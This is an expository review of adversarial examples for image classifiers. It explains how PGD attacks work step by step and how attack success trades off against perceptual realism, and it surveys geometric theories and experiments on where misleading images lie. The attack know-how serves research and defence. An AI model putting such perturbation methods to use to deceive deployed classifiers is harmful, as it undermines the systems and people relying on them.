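# Attack success and perceptual realism in adversarial images: the trade-off and how closeness to natural images is measured

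## What adversarial images are, and four meanings of "close to natural"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or generated so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while people still get it right. The best-known cases are photographs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the interest to a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group could take a picture that a leading classifier labelled correctly and change its pixels, typically by too little for a person to see, so that the classifier gave it a different label.

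Researchers have since found many other ways to mislead classifiers, some of them plainly visible. They still disagree about how close adversarial images can stay to ordinary ones, and how much success an attacker gives up to keep them close. Part of the disagreement is over words, because "close to natural" has at least four meanings and an image can satisfy one while failing another.

### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

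An image classifier takes an image and returns one score per category; the label is the category with the highest score. A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, each with 256 possible values that researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, is 32 by 32 pixels, so its list, x, contains 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the altered image is x′ = x + δ.

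To keep x′ near x, researchers cap the size of δ, usually by one of two measures. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The cap is called the perturbation budget, ε. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values by up to eight levels each. An L2 budget allows a large change in a few places or a faint one everywhere. Attacks that keep to such a budget are called restricted, and all others are called unrestricted.

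Attackers also differ in what they know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has the whole model and its parameters, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has at most the model's answers to some queries. An attacker without access to the target's parameters can still compute an adversarial example on another model, called the surrogate, and submit it to the target. The example often fools the target even when the two models have different architectures and training data, a property called transferability.

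The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, but papers differ in which images they count. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Without that rule, an attack that changed nothing would have a 15% success rate against a model that misclassifies 15% of unaltered images.

### Projected gradient descent

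The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, present it as a way of solving a maximisation problem. Training a classifier relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label y a lower probability. The attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. No formula gives that δ for a neural network, so the attacker climbs in small steps:

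xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

In words:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for every colour value, how the loss would change if that value went up slightly. This is the step that needs access to the model.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every colour value up or down by the step size α accordingly.
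4. Project (the Π in the formula): bring any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. For L-infinity this is plain clipping, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, write as max(−ε, min(δ, ε)).
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the label changes.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts at its original level and moves the same way each time reaches its limit after four steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, is a single step of size ε. (The word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

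PGD usually needs only a few steps against a model without defences. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a common network for ImageNet, the large collection of web photographs on which much of the field tests its models. With ε = 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, the median image took three steps. Three steps from the original can change each colour value by at most 3/255, so at least half of the searches ended before reaching the limit. Models that have had adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, are much more resistant, and some images take thousands of steps against them.

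PGD tries to maximize the loss, but a higher loss does not always produce a wrong label. Liu and colleagues show two altered versions of one picture, both within a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the first, the loss is 1.196, but the correct label is still the most probable at 30%. In the second, the loss is only 1.057, but the attack succeeds because a wrong label has a probability of 57%, against 35% for the correct one. They estimate that PGD misses successful attacks in this way in 1.5% to 3% of cases. Any measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate possible within the budget.

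### Four properties that come apart

Researchers cap ε in the hope that the picture stays as good as unchanged. That hope bundles four properties:

1. Label preservation: people would still give the altered image its original label.
2. Imperceptibility: people do not notice that anyone has altered the image.
3. Realism: the image, seen alone, looks like an ordinary unaltered one.
4. Distribution-closeness: the image is probable under the distribution of natural images, which many authors picture as a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations.

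Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what each may submit: a content-preserving perturbation, an indistinguishable perturbation, or any input that looks non-suspicious. These categories are close to the first three meanings. Which one matters depends on the attacker. Someone in disguise at a guarded checkpoint needs to look like a real person, but the guards have no "before" picture for comparison. As of 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had searched for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change and had not found a compelling example.

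Their example of a visible alteration that preserves the label is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and gets it past an automated copyright filter by cropping the picture, adding a border or filming a television screen. Viewers notice the alteration but don't mind, because the stream still shows the match.

A small perturbation budget does not guarantee that people will still give the image the same label, either. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to alter handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset so that people would read them as different digits, while staying within bounds that defenders treated as harmless. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, their automated method changed the human label in 37% of cases, and alterations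 made by hand did so in 88%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same failure in the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, far below the 0.4 used for digits. Of the 2,629 attacked images that misled their best model, they judged that 727 no longer fitted the original label. About two fifths of those 727 led most of the human judges to the same wrong answer as the model. The count is rough because the judges were three members of the research team plus GPT-4. It also comes from an unusually robust model, and earlier work they cite found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

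Faint noise is the standard example of a change that people don't see but no camera would produce. PGD under an L-infinity bound tends to shift each colour value by roughly plus or minus ε, leaving a speckle whose signs follow the gradient of one particular network. At a small ε, a viewer sees the original photograph. Sensor noise would not be expected to line up with a network's gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues write that such inputs "might never arise in natural data". The evidence that they don't is mostly indirect, since nobody can write down the distribution of natural images. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who knows the attack method in advance can learn to detect its output statistically, though attackers who adapted to the detectors then beat many of them.

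Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is the opposite case. People would hardly notice, and the result is about as probable as the original, since the photographer could have held the camera slightly to the left. But for most photographs, the shift is a large change as measured by any of the usual norms.

A convincing image can also differ visibly from its original. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) imagine an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a new one made to mislead a classifier. The new sign may be smaller and have different lettering. Anyone who saw the two side by side would notice the difference, but someone who saw only the new one would still recognize it as a stop sign. Song and colleagues generate their own images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with and imperceptibility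 does not apply.

Realism and probability are the hardest pair to separate. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from some distribution P, as judged by an idealised observer rather than surveyed viewers. Realism then depends on P, so a handwritten digit is unrealistic as a natural photograph but realistic as an MNIST image. Theis uses coin tosses to show that plausible does not mean probable. If a coin lands heads very slightly more often than tails, the most probable long sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. A weaker test, typicality, requires only that a sample be about as probable as samples from P usually are. With a fair coin, all sequences of a given length are equally probable, so they all pass, including ten tails in a row. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*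 (2025) adds the strictly alternating sequence 101010…, which is typical only in the weakest sense. So a high probability under a model of natural images does not prove that a picture looks like one. Theis's solution also uses the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the image, which no algorithm can compute in general.

An image can have all four properties and still fool a classifier. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously agreed showed a bird or a bicycle. One method the paper lists is guess-and-check, which means trying ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. It is an open question whether an attacker can produce such images on demand.

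### A formal definition

Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people and that the classifier labels differently than they do. This definition includes every small-perturbation example and every ordinary error on an untouched photograph.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human raters, are stricter. They begin with an image x from a source distribution X. It must have exactly one correct label, and the model f must already get it right. The attacker applies some transformation that no pixel-norm bound defines, and the result x′ qualifies if it meets three conditions:

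1. Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. Attack success: f(x′) differs from that label.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a human rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average, and Δ is a tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues use Δ = 0.2.

The requirements on x prevent an attacker from claiming success by leaving alone an image that the model already got wrong, or by switching the model's prediction from one valid label to another in a picture that shows two things. But the definition needs an original image, so it excludes images made from scratch, like those of Song and colleagues.

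The third condition compares x′ with source images, not with an ideal of photographic quality. Many ImageNet pictures are old, low in resolution and unevenly lit, and present-day viewers may find them odd. If raters suspect some untouched pictures of being modified, an absolute standard would count flaws already in the source images against the attack. The relative standard also works for drawings, synthetic scenes and other material that never looked like a photograph. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, an attack would also fail if it tidied pictures up until raters judged them much *less* modified than the originals.

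The label "imperceptibility" is a little misleading here. Fazlija and colleagues set out to capture the informal idea that a person who sees the image on its own does not take it for a modified one. This is closer to realism in the list above, with the source images as the standard of comparison. The three conditions do not require distribution-closeness, so an image can meet them even if it has statistical traces that only software could find. The reference to X suggests that the averages run over images as well as raters. If so, an attack could pass despite a few obvious failures among many good results.

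### Why researchers expect a trade-off

When an attacker is allowed a larger set of altered images that includes all the previous ones, the best attainable success rate can only rise or stay the same, because every misleading image in the smaller set is still available. As Gilmer and colleagues write, "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one". Pixel budgets are nested in this way, since every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255. Human tolerances are nested too, since every attack that passes at Δ = 0.1 also passes at Δ = 0.2.

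Carlini and colleagues use this to check attacks. If measured success ever falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. They also note that an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so that no classifier can do better than guessing. But a grey square has no label to preserve, so it is not an adversarial example in the sense used here. At large budgets, the images counted as successes can therefore include some that people could not label either.

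The argument gives the direction of the exchange and says nothing about how steep it is. Liu and colleagues ran PGD at six budgets against two adversarially trained models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred categories:

| L-infinity budget | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.5% | 59.1% |
| 8/255 | 56.6% | 77.2% |
| 12/255 | 78.8% | 89.6% |
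| 16/255 | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| 20/255 | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| 24/255 | 99.4% | 99.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the first 4/255 increase in perturbation size raises attack success by 25 points, and the last raises it by fewer than two. Over the whole range, success rises by 68 points on CIFAR-10 and by 40 on CIFAR-100. The pattern differs in other settings. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), the success rate of one query-based attack rises from 27% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255, while the undefended network that Doldo and colleagues attacked already had little accuracy left at 4/255.

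These curves also have the wrong horizontal axis for judging realism, because it counts colour levels rather than measuring what people see. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a well-known figure in which pictures at the same L2 distance from one photograph look very different from one another.

The argument also doesn't apply when neither set of changes contains the other. Recolouring a wall and adding faint noise are different kinds of change, so a recolouring attack could beat a noise attack on both success and human ratings without contradicting the argument. Even within one budget, the argument is about the best possible attack, and the attacks people run may fall short of it. At 8/255 on the same CIFAR-10 model, Liu and colleagues raised success from 56.6% to 58.8% by changing only how they searched.

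## Geometric arguments about where misleading images lie

A pixel budget limits how far an altered image can move from its original, but whether the result still resembles a camera image depends on both the size and the direction of the change. Geometric accounts of adversarial examples mostly concern the direction, and nearly all of them assume that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold in pixel space.

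### The manifold hypothesis and the off-manifold conjecture

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. A point picked at random from that space almost always looks like coloured static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and objects have familiar shapes, so most combinations of values never occur. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A common analogy is a sheet of paper hanging in a room. The sheet has two dimensions and the room has three, so a point can be off the sheet but still close to it.

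No one has an equation for this surface, so researchers approximate it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Their codes have 128 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 colour values at the usual network input size. Each autoencoder handled only two categories, such as goldfish and white sharks. Other methods give much lower figures, so the dimension of natural images is only loosely defined.

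An early conjecture was that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images. Training images all lie on this manifold, so training determines a network's outputs there but hardly constrains them elsewhere. A small step off the manifold could then produce almost any label. If the conjecture is right, small-perturbation attacks always move images away from the natural image distribution, even when nobody can see the change. Some defences based on this idea use a model of natural images to move each input back towards the manifold before classifying it.

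### Errors near every point of a sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), usually cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a case in which the conjecture is false. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. All points on a sphere are equally probable, so a misclassified point on the sphere is exactly as natural as any other.

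In "Adversarial Spheres", a small network trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD constrained to the sphere still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains why. Let E be the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere and μ(E) the share of the sphere that E covers. Let d(E) be the average distance from a random point to the nearest point of E. For any classifier whatever, d(E) is at most about

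Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the argument runs as follows:

1. To keep the errors as far as possible from the average point, gather them into one round cap at a pole. By a known result in geometry, any other arrangement of the same size is at least as close.
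2. Measure each point's height along the axis through that pole. In 500 dimensions, the heights of random points follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. Almost all points are therefore close to the equator.
3. A cap that holds the top 1% of points begins 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10.
4. A typical point near the equator has to move only about 0.10 to reach an error. Two random points are typically about 1.41 apart.

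On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends about 11 degrees from the pole. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share extends to within six degrees of the equator.

The theoretical limit on the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as accuracy improves, from 0.10 with one error in a hundred to 0.21 with one in a million. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that this distance was always close to the limit for the network's error rate.

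On the spheres, then, an attacker can succeed without moving further from the data distribution. But the theorem applies only to a classifier that makes some errors. One network in the same paper, with a design well suited to spheres, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) likewise describes a method that gives a near-perfect classifier on the same two spheres, even under attack.

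The bound also relies on data that vary equally in all directions, and images don't. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues checked this on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from a random digit. An ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors only 1.3 away. The hypothetical errors can be so distant because digits vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the rest, so the errors can be placed far out along one of those few directions. The geometry of MNIST therefore does not force errors to be as close as they are, and most of that closeness must come from the network or its training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that the sphere bound is probably not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in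 practice.

### Testing the assumptions on real image classes

Later theorems dropped both the sphere and the need for errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, of adversarial examples, examine one by Ali Shafahi and colleagues. It treats all possible images as a cube with sides of length 1 and supposes that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. Then the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified, or has a differently labelled neighbour within L2 distance ε, is at least

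1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is above 99%. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. In a larger image, the same total change is shared among more colour values, so each value needs to change less.

The weak point is U, because a class packed into a tiny part of the cube has an enormous density there, and the guarantee vanishes. To measure how tightly real classes are packed, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed all the pictures of a class in a box aligned with the directions in which they vary most, and computed its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the box had the same volume as a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of about 0.45. At 96 by 96 pixels, the equivalent cube had 27,648 dimensions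 and sides of about 0.05. Even at the smaller size, the bound guarantees nothing unless the attacker changes a typical colour value by about half of its full range.

The volume estimates are rough. Some classes had only 300 original photographs, so the team made at least 30,000 flipped, cropped, filtered or compressed copies per class. A box around copies of so few photographs is presumably too small, but it would have to be too small by a huge factor for the theorem to be useful here.

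Networks can still be vulnerable when the guarantee of vulnerability fails, because tightly packed classes can be close together and a trained network can draw a bad boundary between them. The same study therefore attacked networks trained on identical pictures at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and recorded the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell as resolution increased, by about sixfold for photographs of food and more than twentyfold for a collection in which the task is to identify the AI image generator that made each picture.

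Vulnerability seems to grow with resolution, but this depends on how the perturbation is measured. For the food photographs, the typical change per colour value fell from about 4.5 of the 255 levels to 1.9 as resolution increased. The total L2 length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. The change per value is probably the better guide to whether anyone would notice, although the study had no human observers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, from the distribution of real images or from the design of the networks.

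### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues take up the idea that adversarial examples leave the image manifold and propose a mechanism for it. In their model, the manifold is a horizontal sheet at mid-height in a room, with cat pictures at some places on it and guacamole pictures at others. A classifier's decision boundary divides the room in two. They argue that training produces a boundary nearly parallel to the sheet and very close to it, rather than the vertical wall one might expect between the cats and the guacamole. This boundary dips just under the cats and rises just over the guacamole.

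"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes two phases of training. In the first, called clinging, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the image manifold. In the second, the boundary slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's confidence can change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, where no training images constrain it.

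If this is right, the shortest way for a cat picture to cross the boundary is straight down, off the manifold, into a region of what the paper calls pseudo-images. The network labels everything there guacamole, though none of it looks like guacamole. This geometry would also explain why perturbations look like noise rather than green and mushy, because the direction towards real guacamole pictures lies along the manifold and the attack moves at right angles to it.

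Shamir and colleagues can see both phases clearly when they train a small network on data that lie on a line in a plane or on a flat sheet in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they can only measure how far test images are from the boundary during training. That distance drops in the first few rounds and then fluctuates, as the model predicts, but it was already small at the start.

Their measurements on real images support the conclusion better than the mechanism. They split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the approximated manifold and a part perpendicular to it. On CIFAR-10, the whole perturbation was 5.6 times as long as the part along the manifold. This is only slightly more than the ratio of 4.9 for a random direction, which is high because only 128 of the 3,072 dimensions belong to the approximated manifold. On the other two collections, the attacks left the manifold less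 steeply than a random direction would, with a ratio of 5.5 against 6.5 on ImageNet and 3.7 against 7 on MNIST.

PGD also needs about four to six times the distance when it has to stay on the manifold, but this result has a similar weakness. If a network's sensitivity pointed in a random direction, confining the attack to the manifold would lengthen it by roughly the same ratios, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet. The shortest path across the boundary mostly leaves the approximated manifold, but so would almost any short path in so many dimensions. Clinging is one possible cause, but the real-image data don't distinguish it from other explanations.

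### Perturbations that predict the class

According to the dimpled-manifold account, an adversarial perturbation has no meaning in natural images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They held that perturbations carry patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class in natural data.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

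E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has applied the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but stops doing so reliably when the image is slightly altered by an attacker. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

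To show that such features exist, they built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say horse.
2. Use PGD to add a faint perturbation until an ordinary network classifies the picture as a horse.
3. File the picture under "horse", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

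When the wrong class was chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the normal test pictures right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harsher version, each class was always given its own fixed wrong label. The network could then learn a consistent but false rule from the visible content, and following that rule would have produced almost no correct answers. The network still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

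This would be hard to explain if the perturbations were meaningless noise. The result also suggests why one adversarial example can fool several networks, since they may all have learned the same faint patterns.

An adversarial image may be unnatural even if the features that mislead the classifier occur in real photographs. The mathematical model that Ilyas and colleagues use to illustrate their theory suggests why. In it, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the appropriate measure of distance divides a shift by the standard deviation of the data in that direction. If natural images had a standard deviation of only 0.001 in some direction, a shift of 0.005 would be invisible but five standard deviations long. Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability in this model comes from this mismatch between the distance that limits the attacker and the distance that suits the data.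 A dog's shape combined with a horse's fine texture can therefore be improbable as a picture of either animal.

### Replies on each side

Shamir and colleagues explain the result of training on the mislabelled set without appealing to features. With the image manifold at height 0, the first network's boundary runs at −1 under the cats and at +1 over the guacamole. An attack moves the cats down to −2 and the guacamole up to +2. The lowered cats are then labelled "guacamole" and the raised guacamole "cat". A second network trained on these images has to run its boundary just above the lowered cats, at −1, and just below the raised guacamole, at +1. This is the same boundary as the first network's, so the second network classifies ordinary cats correctly.

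This works for two classes and one vertical direction, but real images have thousands of off-manifold directions. The drawing also doesn't explain why two separately trained networks would use the same ones. Shamir and colleagues list why adversarial examples transfer between networks as their main open problem. They regard the two theories as complementary, with non-robust features corresponding to the off-manifold directions.

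In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no learnable patterns. His attack requires the perturbation to fool one network while other networks, trained identically from different random starting points, keep the original label. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such images, accuracy on normal photographs was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples exist and say their theory never excluded other causes.

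Crawford and colleagues then measured how common such "adversarial bugs" are in ordinary attacks. They compared how four sister networks responded to each picture before and after the attack, and counted the attack as a bug if their output barely changed. By the loosest of their three cut-offs, bugs made up about 64% of successful attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the faintest attacks mostly exploit quirks of one network, while nearly all attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 use patterns that its sisters also respond to. The quirks are also fragile. When the team randomly applied slight flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to deliberately non-transferable examples, about 86% went back to their original label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the false label 95% of the time.

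Researchers also disagree about how real non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary image content, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) is more favourable, arguing that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with the patterns behind robust, recognisable features, while others are artefacts of the dataset.

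Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features by rebuilding the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network had 42% accuracy under attacks of size 3/255, compared with 4% for a normally trained network. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2%, compared with 62% for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which suggests that the two kinds of feature are hard to separate.

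### How large a region each class occupies

The dimpled-manifold model concerns the boundary close to natural images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead study a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random static and following the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

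They then estimate the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is 10. If only three directions have variance, with values of 8, 1 and 1, the result is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

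For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of a single class it was about 10, and a different estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. On ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 for the network and about 20 for natural photographs. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently assigns to a class exponentially many images that people would see only as static. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment. They found the same in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, where the region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

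Why would a high-dimensional region be close to everything? Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a cube of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + a second term for the ellipsoid's limited width

The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. In each of the D − d dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks, a point cannot line up with it and adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, which is close to the average squared distance of 512 between two random points. With d = 3,060, the first term is 12/6, or 2.

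The second term is negligible for the 20-dimensional ellipsoid but matters for the large one. With ellipsoids about as large as a real network's region, Salvatore and colleagues put the total at about 50 when d reaches the full 3,072. This is a tenth of the squared distance between random points, but much more than an attacker needs, since a perturbation that uses all of an 8/255 budget has a squared length of only about 3. The model explains why high-dimensional regions are relatively close, but not how close they are in practice.

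Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from undefended ones to some of the most robust available. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and these were farther from random starting points. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. A few of their classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and samples from those were recognisable as a deer, a dog or a horse. Nearly all other samples looked like noise.

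This is a correlation. Nobody trained the networks to have low-dimensional regions, so robustness training could be producing both effects. The relation is also loose in places. One network with 43% accuracy under attack still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class.

The sampling method is another reason for caution. Pure static has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If the search moves only a short way from static to reach the region, its samples will still be mostly static, so their ratio will be high too. In that case, the high measured dimension is partly a result of the short distance.

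Salvatore and colleagues also object to the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that if non-robust features fully explained adversarial images, networks would only have to ignore those features to become robust, yet in robust networks the entire region for each class shrinks. This objection is suggestive at best, since a network that stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns might well show the same shrinkage.

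The perceptual-manifold argument about where misleading images lie is statistical. Nearly all of the region that a network labels "cat" is static, so the point in that region nearest to a dog photograph is unlikely to be a natural image. But the argument is about the size of the whole region, which could also contain a few natural-looking dog pictures. Salvatore and colleagues say that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, citing work by David Stutz and colleagues, who found some on the manifold.

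## Experiments that keep misleading images on the natural distribution

Geometric arguments don't establish how many misleading images lie on the distribution of natural images, or how hard they are to find. To test this, researchers search for errors without leaving the distribution. Because that distribution is unknown, some have created simple images whose distribution they know exactly. Others have trained generative models to imitate a real collection, or gathered ordinary photographs that classifiers mislabel.

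### Squiggles with a known recipe

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to say whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve as a picture of 60 by 60 pixels:

1. Pick a list of random numbers that defines the curve. This list is the picture's latent code. In the main experiments it has 1,200 entries, which set the size, frequency and phase of 300 waves.
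2. Compute 100 points along the curve.
3. Join the points and check whether the line crosses itself. This gives the true label without any human judge.
4. Shade each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point.

The data manifold here is the set of all images the program can draw. An attacker who changes the latent code gets another squiggle from that set, but changing the pixels directly almost always produces an image outside it.

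After training on 66 million squiggles without repeats, the network classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. A PGD attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15 cut its accuracy to 12.86%, with changes that are very hard to see. For the attack on the latent code, Kindermans and Staats tried nine budgets from about 0.02 to 4.8. They recomputed the true label each time, because bending a curve can undo a crossing and change the label. Accuracy was lowest at a budget of 0.075, where it was still 94.8%.

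The 94.8% probably overstates the network's robustness, since budgets above 0.075 did less damage, which is a sign of an imperfect search. PGD maximised the loss for the original label, and at large budgets it often did this by changing the true label too, or by turning the curve into an easier one. A search that held the true label fixed would presumably have found more errors, but it would have needed to find many more to match the pixel attack.

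The two attacks also cause different kinds of mistake. Kindermans and Staats measured each squiggle's difficulty by estimating how far its latent code has to move before its true label changes. The smallest distance they tested was enough to change the label for about 6% of ordinary squiggles, compared with 53% of those the network got wrong without any attack. Errors from the latent attack were also closer to the true boundary than ordinary squiggles, and many look ambiguous to people. The pixel attack worked on nearly any squiggle, including plain loops with an obvious crossing.

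If the network fails on altered pixels because it was never trained on anything off the manifold, training on noisy pictures should help. When Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a typical length of 4.8, which is 32 times the attack's budget, to the training images, accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Most of the remaining errors were again on difficult squiggles.

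Noise training had helped much less on photographs in earlier work with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and even for squiggles it became harder as the pictures grew. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under the pixel attack. The latent attack became almost useless, leaving accuracy at 98.62%. The network also needed a lot of data. The full training set is about 55 times the size of ImageNet's, and with about 33,000 distinct squiggles the network reached only 89.35% accuracy on unattacked pictures. The experiment shows that attacks on the manifold achieve little against a nearly perfect classifier, but no such classifier exists for photographs.

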